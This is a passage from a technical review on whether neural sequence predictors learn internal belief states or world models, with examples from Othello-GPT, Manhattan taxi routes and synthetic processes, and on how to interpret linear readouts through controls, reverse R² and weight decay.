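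However, a network that forecasts well is almost guaranteed to produce the Bloch Walk result. If x and z are the coordinates of the state in the disk, the four symbols have probabilities 0.25 + 0.069z, 0.25 − 0.069z, 0.25 + 0.069x and 0.25 − 0.069x, so the probabilities for the next symbol determine the whole state. Over this narrow range, the log odds between the first two symbols are almost exactly proportional to z, and the log odds between the other two are almost exactly proportional to x. Since the output layer computes log odds as a linear function of the final activations, those activations must contain an almost undistorted copy of the disk in any network that predicts the Bloch Walk well. The experiment is good evidence against the three-symbol description, but it can't show that the network tracks anything beyond its next forecast.

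### Several hidden factors at once

Realistic systems have many parts, and a joint belief about all of them can need far more dimensions than any residual stream has. For example, twenty parts with three states each have about 3.5 billion combinations, and a joint belief needs almost as many dimensions. But if each observation leaves the parts independent of one another, an observer can keep a separate belief about each part without losing any information, which takes only 40 dimensions.

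In 2026, Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers learn one joint belief about several processes or a separate belief about each. They ran three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks side by side and merged the five symbols at each step into one of 432 tokens, whose labels did not reveal that they had parts. The joint belief varies in 242 dimensions, whereas the five separate beliefs together vary in only 10.

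Accounting for 95 per cent of the variance in the activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. By this measure, separate beliefs would need 10 dimensions and a joint belief would need 135. The main network had 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint belief, but networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results.

The researchers then varied the symbols of one factor while holding the other four fixed, and recorded the directions in which the activations moved. Each factor had about two main directions, nearly at right angles to those of the other factors. The five factors had a total of 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when counted together, so they shared few directions.

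The output layer may explain part of this. When the factors are independent, a token's probability is the product of the probabilities of its five parts, so its log probability is a sum of five terms. A network can compute that sum much more simply from five separate sets of numbers, 12 in total, than from a joint belief. Shai and colleagues also acknowledge that each factor's belief corresponds one to one with the forecast of its next symbol. The experiment therefore shows that the representation is factored, but not whether it encodes beliefs or forecasts.

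Separate beliefs about each factor can be sufficient even when some factors influence others. In one experiment, Shai and colleagues arranged the five factors in a chain, so that each factor's behavior depended on the symbols of the factors before it. The factors were still independent given the tokens, and the transformer again learned separate beliefs.

Another experiment broke this independence by replacing some tokens with random ones. Because an observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, its beliefs about the different factors become correlated, and representing them separately loses some information. At every noise level, the transformers still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed near 10 with 20 per cent noise, but with more noise they later used more dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy. Training therefore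 seems to find the factored form first, even when a better solution exists.

The result was less clear for recurrent networks. Linear readouts recovered all five factors from plain recurrent networks and LSTMs, but in wider networks the variance spread over more dimensions than the factored form requires.

### Looking for beliefs in natural text

Nobody can write down the hidden states of English, so there are no exact beliefs to compare with a language model's activations. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a known hidden state to text. A language model wrote ordinary prose while Jerpelea shifted its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. The hidden state was the choice of direction, which stayed the same from one token to the next with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighboring position on a ring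 of eight. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone.

An observer who knew the teacher's exact probabilities could identify the current state 76 per cent of the time. A linear readout from the new transformer identified it 58 per cent of the time and had an R² of 0.49 against the exact belief.

Much of that score does not depend on having learned the ring. A control network, trained on text in which the state jumped to any of the other seven positions with equal probability, had an R² of 0.41 on the same test documents. The control had learned how each state affects the text but not how the states follow one another on the ring, so only the remaining 0.08 is evidence that the main network had learned the ring's transitions. The two networks also scored the same at the start of each document, before the state first changed, which supports this interpretation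 because knowledge of the transitions is useless there.

Jerpelea also averaged the activations for each state, using only these opening stretches so that traces of a previous state could not affect the averages. Of the 2,520 circular orders of the eight states, the true one gave the best fit to a circle. But the circle explained only 38 per cent of the variance among the averages, and the study covers one hidden process and one teacher.

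In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Raphaël Sarfati and colleagues gave existing language models sequences of random numbers and examined how the activations encoded the mean and spread of the source. The beliefs lay on curved surfaces, and the researchers could not reconstruct the joint surface by adding one part for the mean and another for the spread. A linear readout, or a search for separate perpendicular subspaces, could miss a representation like this. The study covers only numerical inputs.

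In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for simplexes in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B without knowing what the hidden states might be. Levinson started with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Levinson then grouped related features and kept 13 groups whose activity seemed to fill a triangle or a tetrahedron.

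Such a shape can arise without any belief, for instance if each feature covers a different kind of context. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the simplex predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 selected groups passed, either near the corners or in the interior, while none of three random groups did. Three is a small number for comparison, because even if random groups passed as often as the selected ones, there would be a 23 per cent chance that all three would fail.

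For only one of the five groups, changing the activations also shifted the model's text in the expected direction more than it did for the random groups. The corners of that group's simplex seemed to correspond to first-, second- and third-person writing. But the group passed the prediction test only near the corners. In the interior, where a belief would be divided between states, the best single feature predicted the next token better than the position in the simplex did. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary and says confirming it would require text with reliable labels for the hidden state, which does not yet exist.

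## When does a good predictor fail to learn the hidden state?

A sequence predictor can forecast well without learning the full hidden state when the part it misses hardly affects its training loss. This can happen because different states allow the same next observation, because the training data rarely contain the situations that distinguish those states, or because a variable improves the forecasts only slightly. A transformer can also forecast perfectly without holding the full state in its activations at any moment.

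Most of the evidence comes from board games and street maps. In these systems the belief state is the same as the true state, so a poor match can't be due to noise.

### Different states, same next move

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. The hidden state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal if its column has room. A predictor that always gives each column a probability of one seventh has no information about the board. Yet if each column can hold 1,000 discs, the predictor's next move is legal in more than 99 per cent of all states.

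Longer sequences can distinguish states that a single move can't. Suppose two boards differ only in the first column, which has room for 1,000 discs and holds 990 on one board and 995 on the other. Dropping six more discs into that column is legal on the first board and illegal on the second, but no shorter sequence distinguishes them.

A predictor that allowed exactly the legal moves after every possible sequence would also get the longer sequences right, because each is a series of single moves. Vafa, Chen and colleagues prove that such a predictor recovers the system's rules completely. A nearly perfect score doesn't guarantee this, because the few errors may occur exactly where the states differ.

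### What a transformer can leave in the past

Suppose every sequence starts with a random letter, continues with a hundred random digits and ends by repeating the letter. A recurrent network has to carry the letter in its activations through all hundred steps, although the letter doesn't help predict any of the digits. A transformer can leave the letter in its record of the first position and retrieve it at the end. While it predicts the digits, its final-layer activations can be the same whichever letter came first, without making its predictions less accurate. Teoh and colleagues cite a proof that even exact next-token prediction does not guarantee a belief state in a transformer's final activations. In the RRXOR experiment, a milder case, the beliefs could be read only from all the layers together.

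### The board inside Othello models

In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then flip to the player's color. One move can change many squares, so a list of moves doesn't show the current board directly. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on such lists without giving it the rules or the board. In the synthetic games that most later work uses, each move is chosen at random from the legal ones, so the best prediction depends only on which moves are legal.

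Nonlinear readouts recovered the contents of each square with 0.88 to 0.98 accuracy, while linear readouts reached only 0.76 to 0.79, according to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, warns that a nonlinear readout may itself compute the board instead of finding it in the network. An experiment by Li and colleagues partly answers this concern. When they edited the board encoded in the activations, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Its predictions would not have changed if it did not use those activations.

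A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that linear readouts work better if they classify discs as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white. To see why, let c be a disc's color and p the color of the player to move, with black as +1 and white as −1. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it doesn't. Then c = p × m. No weighted sum of p and m equals their product, so a linear readout can miss the color even when the activations encode both p and m perfectly. The linear readouts scored low more because testers had them classify discs by color than because the activations lacked the information.

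Some of the board is also easy to predict without tracking flips, because the move list shows who placed each disc. *How High Is 0.6?* therefore compares the readouts' accuracy with that of a baseline that assumes no disc ever flips. Only accuracy above that baseline is evidence that the network tracks flips. By this measure, the evidence for an internal board is strongest when discs are labelled "mine" or "theirs".

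*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual account of OthelloGPT, in which the network updates an internal board after each move and then uses that board to find the legal moves. The activations also linearly encode which discs the latest move flipped. Researchers have decoded the board even from transformers with one layer and one attention head, though deeper networks represent it more strongly.

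*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. The models learned very similar board features, so the original result is unlikely to be specific to one architecture. Yuan and Søgaard conclude that the models learned the board's layout. But the layout stays fixed throughout a game, so a model could learn it without tracking the discs.

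Critics doubt that the network uses one coherent board. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) argues that readouts show what information is present but not what the network does with it. It also cites a 2024 analysis by jylin04 and colleagues, which found that Othello-GPT's internal model is fragmented. Vafa and colleagues describe that finding as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules instead of one general procedure. Together, such rules could produce a readable board in most positions but fail in unusual ones, so the readout results and the criticism can both be right.

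### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues (2024) also trained transformers on routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. The hidden state was the destination and the current intersection, which was one of 4,580. Some models learned from shortest paths, some from shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and some from random walks. Between 96 and 99 per cent of the routes they produced for new pairs of origins and destinations were valid.

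Two further tests checked whether the model had learned the underlying state, which is the current intersection and the destination. Sequence compression takes two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. Sequence distinction takes two routes that lead to different states and finds the shortest continuations that are legal after only one of them. Its recall is the share of these continuations that the model also allows after only that route.

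| Training routes | Legal next turn | Linear readout of intersection | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Altered street lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The detour test replaces a tenth of the model's turns with other legal ones. Models trained on shortest paths almost never recovered, even though their activations usually revealed the current intersection.

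Some of these low scores reflect the training data more than a failure to learn the state. A shortest path never includes a legal turn in the wrong direction, so an ideal predictor of shortest paths would give such turns almost no probability and score poorly on distinction. It would also have no training on what to do after a detour. When street lengths are altered, the route so far gives information about which streets are short on that map. The best prediction can then differ between two routes to the same intersection with the same destination, so the state includes more than the intersection and destination.

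The random-walk model's errors are harder to explain away. It distinguished different states almost perfectly, but in half the cases it treated two routes to the same state differently. Its activations encoded the current intersection, yet its predictions also depended on details of the route. The test is strict, because it counts a turn as allowed if the model gives it a probability above 1 per cent, so a small difference near that threshold can make a pair of routes fail.

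Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes. The map contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the flaws in the model's map.

Training data mattered in Othello too. The model trained on synthetic games did well on compression and distinction, but the one trained on championship games did poorly on both. After forced random moves, the synthetic model still played nearly perfect games, while the championship model failed immediately. Strong players visit a narrow range of positions, so a model can predict their games using fewer of the rules.

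### What a model carries over to new tasks

Another test checks whether a model uses the state when it learns something new. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues randomly labeled each state 0 or 1 and trained a network further on 100 labeled sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that generalizes by state should give the same label to sequences that reach the same state, and often different labels to sequences that reach different states. They scored each property from 0, for an uninformative model, to 1.

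In one system, a walker on a line of five positions can step left, step right or stay. The three middle positions allow the same moves, so only a longer sequence of moves can tell them apart. All the networks predicted legal moves every time. The transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same state alike and 0.68 for separating different states. The LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92, and the other recurrent and state-space models beat the transformer on both measures. This fits the idea that recurrence encourages a network to compress its past.

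On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 for the same board and 0.62 for different boards. A transformer without any earlier training on games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves made different boards harder to separate. The effect was strongest for boards with the same legal moves, where the score was 0.46, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. When the researchers trained networks to output the full board, the networks often got the board wrong but its set of legal moves exactly right. The networks seemed to merge states that their original training gave them little reason to separate, although a score of 0.46 means the merging was far from complete.

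The network may still have had a useful representation of the board despite these scores. The test positions all came from reorderings of the same ten-move openings, so many of the boards were similar. A network that represented each square accurately might still extend a random label from one board to a similar one. The trained transformer also learned real properties of the board much better than the untrained one. For example, it identified which player had more discs with 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for the untrained transformer.

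In the same study's work on planetary orbits, the transformer's forecasts had an R² above 0.9999, but a forecast that repeated the planet's last position would have scored above 0.998, though the transformer's squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller. After further training on forces, the transformer implied a nonsensical law of gravity that was different in each of five samples of solar systems. A simple method with access to the true state recovered the correct law every time.

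That comparison favors the method with the true state, because a planet's mass affects the force on it but barely affects its orbit, so recorded positions can't determine the mass. However, Vafa and colleagues also supplied two force values from each test system, which largely makes up for this. They found similarly poor results for pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motion does depend on both masses, so an unobservable variable can't be the whole explanation for the failure.

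### Variables worth too little loss

A variable may not be worth learning even if the observations reveal it. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) distinguishes whether training data can identify a variable (reachability), whether the variable becomes readable from the activations (admission), and which source of information supplies it (assignment).

In one simulated environment, a hidden coefficient set how strongly each value of an observed quantity depended on the previous value. The coefficient stayed fixed within an episode and changed between episodes. No single observation revealed it, but a linear readout from the products of successive observations predicted it with an R² of 0.81. Readouts from the activations of five trained recurrent models had an R² of about zero. Vakalis calculated that using the coefficient would have reduced the models' training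 loss by only about 0.3 per cent.

The networks could represent the coefficient. When Vakalis added an output trained to predict it, the readout from the activations reached 0.78 in one run. In another run the network memorized the training episodes instead, but giving the new target ten times the weight raised the score to 0.73. Forecast accuracy hardly changed, so the forecasts alone would not have shown whether the network had learned the coefficient. The analysis is exploratory and covers one environment. In another environment, a similar model did learn a hidden parameter from statistics over time.

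How much a variable reduces the loss is also not enough to predict how a network learns it. Vakalis built a system in which a parameter was available both from single observations and from the system's response to actions over time. Networks could learn it from either source alone. Vakalis predicted in advance that, with both available, the network would use the source whose removal increased the loss more. Instead, the network relied on single observations even when removing the other source would have increased the loss more.

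Chance can also affect whether a network learns a variable. In one setting where the parameter was just becoming learnable from the responses over time, it became readable in 9 of 20 training runs with the same design, data and training length. One network's failure to learn a variable is therefore weak evidence that the training method can't produce a network that does. A low readout score also doesn't prove that the information is absent. In another of Vakalis's experiments, information too faint for the readout to detect still improved the forecasts slightly.

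Networks can also encode information that the next prediction doesn't seem to require. In 2026, an independent researcher tested the hypothesis that small transformers encode a feature only if the next token depends on it. The researcher published two predictions before training the networks, and both were wrong. In mazes, the next step depends on the current cell and the goal, so the starting cell should have faded from the activations. A readout identified it 20 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for an untrained network. In web server logs, a running count of large responses was also readable, even after the researcher controlled for the fact that the count tends to rise along the sequence.

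These failures do not explain why the networks encoded the features. The starting cell is part of the input, and attention may copy it forward. A running count could help forecast later requests even if no forecast strictly requires it. The results do show that judging what a forecast needs does not reliably predict what a network will encode.

### Training a network to keep a state

Vakalis's extra output works only if someone already knows the missing variable and can supply its values. Teoh and colleagues propose Next-Latent Prediction (NextLat), which needs no such labels. It trains a small additional network to predict the transformer's next final-layer activations from its current ones and the next token. If both these predictions and the transformer's next-token forecasts are exact, the current activations are enough to forecast the next token, compute the activations that follow it,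 and forecast the token after that. Repeating these steps gives forecasts for the whole future sequence, so the activations form a belief state.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the activations discard irrelevant history or that a linear readout can recover the state. Teoh and colleagues tested the method on the Manhattan random walks. The table compares it with ordinary training and multi-token prediction, which trains a network to predict several future tokens from the same activations.

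| Training method | Compression | Valid routes with 75% random detours | Effective dimensions of the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 0.65 | 85% | 160 |
| Multi-token prediction | 0.64 | 95% | 58 |
| NextLat | 0.71 | 95% | 53 |

NextLat produced the most compact activations and the highest compression score. But multi-token prediction matched its robustness to detours and achieved most of the reduction in dimensions, so predicting further ahead may account for much of the benefit. Even with NextLat, the model treated routes to the same state differently in 29 per cent of cases.

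The benefit was clearer in a task that required tracking a series of rearrangements of five objects. The transformers were trained on sequences of 12 tokens and failed on longer ones. NextLat also trained a small network alongside its transformer. When run as a recurrent network, this small network stayed more than 95 per cent accurate on sequences of 36 tokens. It had learned an update rule that the transformer could not apply for that long.

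Gains on ordinary text were small. With 1.3 billion parameters, the better version of NextLat averaged 59.2 per cent on a set of language benchmarks, compared with 58.8 per cent for ordinary training. It was slightly worse at predicting the next token in held-out text, with a perplexity of 10.88 compared with 10.52 for ordinary training (lower is better). Teoh and colleagues did not study the structure of the learned activations, so it's unclear how closely the activations correspond to any particular hidden state.

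Multi-token prediction can also merge states that should stay separate, because it pulls together paths that share a future, whether or not the steps between them are legal. Zhong, Liao and colleagues demonstrate this in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) with two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. Both C and D lead to E, so training the model to predict E two steps after A also strengthens the step from A to D, which never occurs.

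The proposed remedy, LSE-MTP, trains the network to keep each longer-range prediction close to the activations that the network produces after processing the true intermediate tokens. It also keeps the prediction close to the network's stored vector for the target token. When the network predicted four tokens ahead on random graphs, this reduced the probability of an illegal shortcut from about 0.010 to 0.006 per cent. Ordinary next-token training was still better, at 0.003 per cent.

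On Manhattan shortest paths, the version of LSE-MTP that looks eight tokens ahead raised compression from 0.108 to 0.143. The share of valid routes with 1 per cent detours rose from 69 to 73 per cent, and the linear readout of the intersection improved from 0.93 to 0.97. But distinction precision, the share of the model's distinctions that are real, fell from 0.36 to 0.29. Every version Zhong and colleagues tested had lower distinction precision than ordinary training, though they describe the method as balancing compression and distinction.

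These compression scores can't be compared with NextLat's because the two studies used different kinds of routes. In the original Manhattan experiments, switching from shortest paths to random walks raised compression from 0.10 to 0.50, far more than either training method did. The random-walk model was also larger and trained on about 30 times as many sequences, so the variety of routes may not explain the whole increase.

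## What does an accurate linear readout prove?

An accurate linear readout proves only that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the state on data like the test data. Controls can show whether training put that information there, and variance measures show how much of the network's activity the state accounts for. Finding out whether the network uses the state in its forecasts requires experiments that change the activations.

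### How to fit and score a readout

The researcher records the frozen network's activation vector h and the true state s at every step of new simulated sequences. The researcher then fits the linear readout on some of the sequences and scores it on the rest.

All the steps of a sequence should fall on the same side of this split. In most physical systems successive steps are nearly identical, so a random split of steps puts near copies of the test data into the fitting data. This problem is worse for a variable that stays fixed throughout an episode, like the hidden coefficient in Vakalis's experiments. With 500 activations and 100 episodes, a linear map has enough weights to give each episode its own value. It could score close to 1 on held-out steps from those episodes and 0 or worse on new ones. To prevent this, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent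 World Models*, fitted their readouts on 80 per cent of the episodes and scored them on the rest.

Fitting usually relies on ridge regression, which chooses the weights W and constants b that minimize:

Σ ‖s − W h − b‖² + α ‖W‖²

The penalty in the second term depends on the scale of the activations. If all the activations shrink to a quarter of their size, the readout needs weights four times as large, and the penalty on them grows sixteenfold. This affects comparisons between networks. Kutluozen and colleagues compared a trained vision network with untrained copies whose activations had 14 to 29 times less variance. With α fixed at 1, forward R² was 0.88 for the trained network and 0.33 for an untrained one. When they chose α separately for each network by cross-validation within the fitting data, the scores were 0.91 and 0.66, so more than half of the original gap had come from the penalty.

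### What each control excludes

A readout score means little without a control score for comparison. The table lists five controls and what a high score on each would imply.

| Control | What the researcher does | What a high control score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Pairs each activation vector with the state from a random step | The procedure overfits or leaks test data |
| Swapped sequences | Pairs each sequence's activations with another sequence's states | The time step alone predicts the state |
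| Untrained network | Gives the same architecture random weights | Training was not needed to make the state readable |
| Recent observations | Fits the readout to raw observations instead of activations | The state is easy to compute from the input |
| Control task | Replaces the state with a random label for each input | The readout can memorize |

Fitting a regression to shuffled labels shows how well it can do by chance. With d activations and N independent steps, a linear fit to shuffled labels has an expected R² of d/(N − 1) on the data used for fitting. For 500 activations and 1,001 steps, that is 0.5. On held-out data, R² should be zero or below, and a higher score means the procedure is faulty.

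Shuffling individual steps can miss a simpler explanation. If every simulated rocket starts on the ground and climbs, activations that encode only the time step will predict its height fairly well. Swapping whole sequences preserves this trend, so it gives a fairer baseline. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. Its readouts predict whether activations from one point in a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when transplanted. Activations from earlier points do so more often, so the control shuffles outcomes only among activations from the same position. The readouts still beat this control by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

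The untrained network is necessary because random weights can preserve a lot of information. An untrained recurrent network already mixes recent observations and carries traces of older ones forward. Kutluozen and colleagues tested vision networks on SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes with people and animals at known positions. Each network turns a single image into a vector, so none is a sequence predictor. A linear readout of the positions from one of them, ResNet-50, scored 0.95 before training and 0.93 after.

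On SVG-World, a readout from the raw pixels of shrunken images scored 0.995, higher than readouts from any of the trained networks, though it also had more inputs. The positions were easy to compute from the images, so a high score on this task is poor evidence that a network has learned anything about position.

For linear systems, a readout from enough recent observations will always score near 1 against the filter estimate, because the estimate is a weighted sum of recent inputs and outputs. In Sattar and colleagues' experiments, the 50 numbers that entered the network therefore already contained the information. Their result is informative because four hidden units retained it. A wider network needs a stricter test, because even an untrained linear network with 50 or more units would generally preserve all 50 numbers, and a linear readout could then recover the estimate almost perfectly.

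### Can the readout learn the task by itself?

Control tasks measure how much a readout can memorize. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied readouts of parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random. A word kept its tag wherever it appeared, so a readout could succeed only by recognizing the word and memorizing the tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control.

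On parts of speech, a linear readout reached 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A readout with one hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the readout with a hidden layer did slightly better on the control than on the real task. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity on parts of speech to 16.6 points and reduced accuracy almost not at all. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit the complexity of such readouts, did not reliably raise selectivity.

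Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer seems to hold the information. ELMo's first layer was more accurate than its second (97.2 versus 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was 5.4 points lower. The first layer may have scored well because it makes individual words easier to recognize.

For the Mess3 process, a similar control would assign a random number to each of the 243 possible five-letter strings and fit a linear readout to predict the number for the latest five letters. With 64 activations, the readout can explain at most about 26 per cent of the variance on average, because it has 64 adjustable directions for 242 independent differences between strings. A readout that scores far higher on the beliefs therefore can't be doing so by memorizing strings.

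*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that readouts need baselines but objects to using control tasks as the baseline. The best possible model for a control task is a pure memorizer, so the task is unlike language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb. Selectivity thus compares two tasks that differ in more than whether the labels are meaningful. The method is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as a baseline for readouts.

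### Why random features can be enough

The readout may memorize, but a network can also be so rich that a linear readout can recover almost anything from it. Kutluozen and colleagues explain this with a theory of random features that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007.

Let q be the network's input, which for a sequence predictor is the history of observations. A random feature ψ(q, ω) is a fixed function of q with randomly chosen weights ω, such as the output of an untrained unit. For a suitable family of features, any sufficiently smooth variable s(q) equals an average over all possible features, each multiplied by some coefficient β(ω):

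s(q) = average over ω of β(ω) ψ(q, ω)

A network with d random units contains a sample of d such features. If we give each unit the weight β(ω)/d, the weighted sum estimates the average. Its expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where K is the largest value a feature can take and R² is the average of β(ω)². Complicated variables need larger coefficients and therefore more units. If K is 1 and R² is 10, the expected squared error with a thousand units is at most 0.01. For a variable with variance 1, that corresponds to a forward R² of at least 0.99 from an untrained network.

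The argument applies only to variables that the input determines. When observations are noisy, a readout from random features of the history can recover the filter estimate or the belief state, but no further information about the true state.

It also assumes enough units, and real networks may have too few. On SVG-World, the untrained vision network with 768 activations scored 0.66, well below the trained network's 0.91. Training had made the positions easier to read, but we can't tell from a readout score alone whether the positions shape most of the activity or only a small part of it.

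### How much of the activity the state explains

Reverse R² addresses this question. It is the share of the activations' variance that a linear map from the state explains. It may be below 1 even for a network that represents the state as prominently as possible, because a linear map from r independent state variables can produce variation in at most r directions. No r directions hold more of the variance than the r leading principal components, which are the directions in which the activations vary most. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore use the share of variance in those components as a ceiling for reverse R².

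They also measure spectral concentration, which is how closely the leading directions themselves follow the state. It is calculated by rescaling the r leading principal components to equal variance and finding the share of their variance that the state explains linearly.

The table applies these measures to ten uncorrelated directions of activity. Two hold the state exactly and eight hold unrelated quantities.

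| Variance of each state direction | Variance of each unrelated direction | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Ceiling | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2/34 = 0.06 | 8/34 = 0.24 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 8/16 = 0.50 | 8/16 = 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1 | 8/8.08 = 0.99 | 8/8.08 = 0.99 | 1 |

Forward R² is 1 in every row. In the top row, the state accounts for 6 per cent of the activity and the strongest directions are unrelated to it. In the middle row, the state occupies the two strongest directions, as the ceiling shows, even though reverse R² is only 0.50.

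Reverse R² depends on the scale of each direction, a weakness that forward R² lacks. If we shrink the eight unrelated directions in the top row to a twentieth of their size and have the next layer multiply them by 20, the forecasts and the forward R² of an unpenalized readout stay the same, but reverse R² rises from 0.06 to 0.96. Good forecasts alone don't determine these scales, just as they don't determine the coordinates of a linear system's state. Kutluozen and colleagues checked part of this problem by rescaling every unit of a vision network to the same variance, which changed reverse R² only from 0.181 to 0.175. That check does not cover directions that combine several units.

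### What weight decay changes

Something in training has to favor one scale over another. Weight decay can do this because it penalizes large weights, which are needed to read a variable from a direction with little variance.

Kutluozen and colleagues showed the effect in a simulation with two hidden variables. The network received 256 random cosine functions of the variables, turned them into 1,024 activations, and learned to output the two variables through a linear readout. After training, they fitted new readouts. For the last column of the table, they fitted the readout to points near the center of the variables' range and tested it on points farther out.

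| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | R² on outer points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Untrained | close to 1 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

With about 100 units, the untrained network's forward R² was already close to 1, so forward R² could not distinguish it from the trained networks. Reverse R² separated all three networks. Spectral concentration separated them less clearly, because the untrained network's two strongest directions also followed the variables fairly well.

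Dividing reverse R² by its ceiling would have hidden much of the difference. The untrained network's two strongest directions held about 25 per cent of its variance, so a reverse R² of 0.2 is about four fifths of its maximum. The network trained without weight decay was almost at its ceiling of 0.80. Raw reverse R² and its share of the ceiling measure different things, so a tester should report both.

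The network in this simulation learned from the true values of the hidden variables. The experiment shows that weight decay can make a state dominate the activations, but not that training on forecasts would do the same.

### What the vision models show

On SVG-World, Kutluozen and colleagues compared six trained vision transformers with untrained copies, using 12 position variables as the state. Forward R² was 0.86 to 0.91 for the trained networks and 0.45 to 0.74 for the untrained ones. Reverse R² separated the two groups more sharply, at 0.17 to 0.26 for the trained networks and at most 0.03 for the untrained ones. But the trained networks reached only 26 to 38 per cent of their ceilings for reverse R², so most of the activity in their leading directions reflected something other than position.

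In the DINOv3 family of models, a linear readout recovered the positions more accurately from the largest version than from the smallest, but the positions explained a smaller share of the variation in the largest version's activity. Forward R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169.

A high reverse R² can mislead too. On dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes on a black background, an untrained DINOv3 network had a reverse R² of 0.61 and a forward R² of 0.16. After training, its reverse R² was 0.09. The untrained network's activity varied almost entirely along one direction. The state variables predicted most of that variation, so reverse R² was high, but one direction can't hold several independent variables, so most of the state was missing.

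The researchers also tested whether readouts transfer to new conditions. SVG-World shows the same layouts in two drawing styles, and a readout that captures position should work in both. For DINOv3, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles, while for the untrained network it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. But CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, transferred barely better than its untrained copy, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.31. A similar test for a sequence predictor would fit the readout under one kind of control input and score it under another.

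### The same problem in models of neural recordings

Neuroscientists had faced this problem several years earlier. They record the spikes of many neurons and train a network to reconstruct them, hoping that its internal activity will reveal the simpler dynamics behind the recordings. The same question applies to these networks' activations, although the networks usually receive the whole recording before reconstructing it, so they don't predict the next observation.

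*Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models* (Sedler, Versteeg and Pandarinath, 2022) tested such networks on simulated neurons driven by a known system with three state variables. It scored them on rate R², which measures how well the network reproduces the neurons' true firing rates, and state R², which is another name for reverse R².

Recurrent networks with enough units reproduced the firing rates well, but their state R² never exceeded 0.69. A neural ODE, in which a separate network computes how fast the state changes, reached 0.94 with just three state variables. The difference comes largely from how the two designs update the state. In a recurrent network, the number of units limits both the size of the state and the complexity of the update, so the network needs more than three units to follow a complicated three-variable system. A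 neural ODE can keep three state variables and use a larger network to update them.

Surplus activity can also persist because nothing penalizes it. Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts*, found that about six of the ten internal dimensions in models with a linear output layer had no effect on the predicted firing rates. They then designed an output layer in which nearly every internal change must affect the predictions. With three dimensions, models using this layer had an average state R² of 0.93, compared with 0.89 for an ordinary nonlinear output layer and 0.70 for a linear one. With more than three dimensions, the score fell quickly for the ordinary nonlinear layer but stayed high for the new one.

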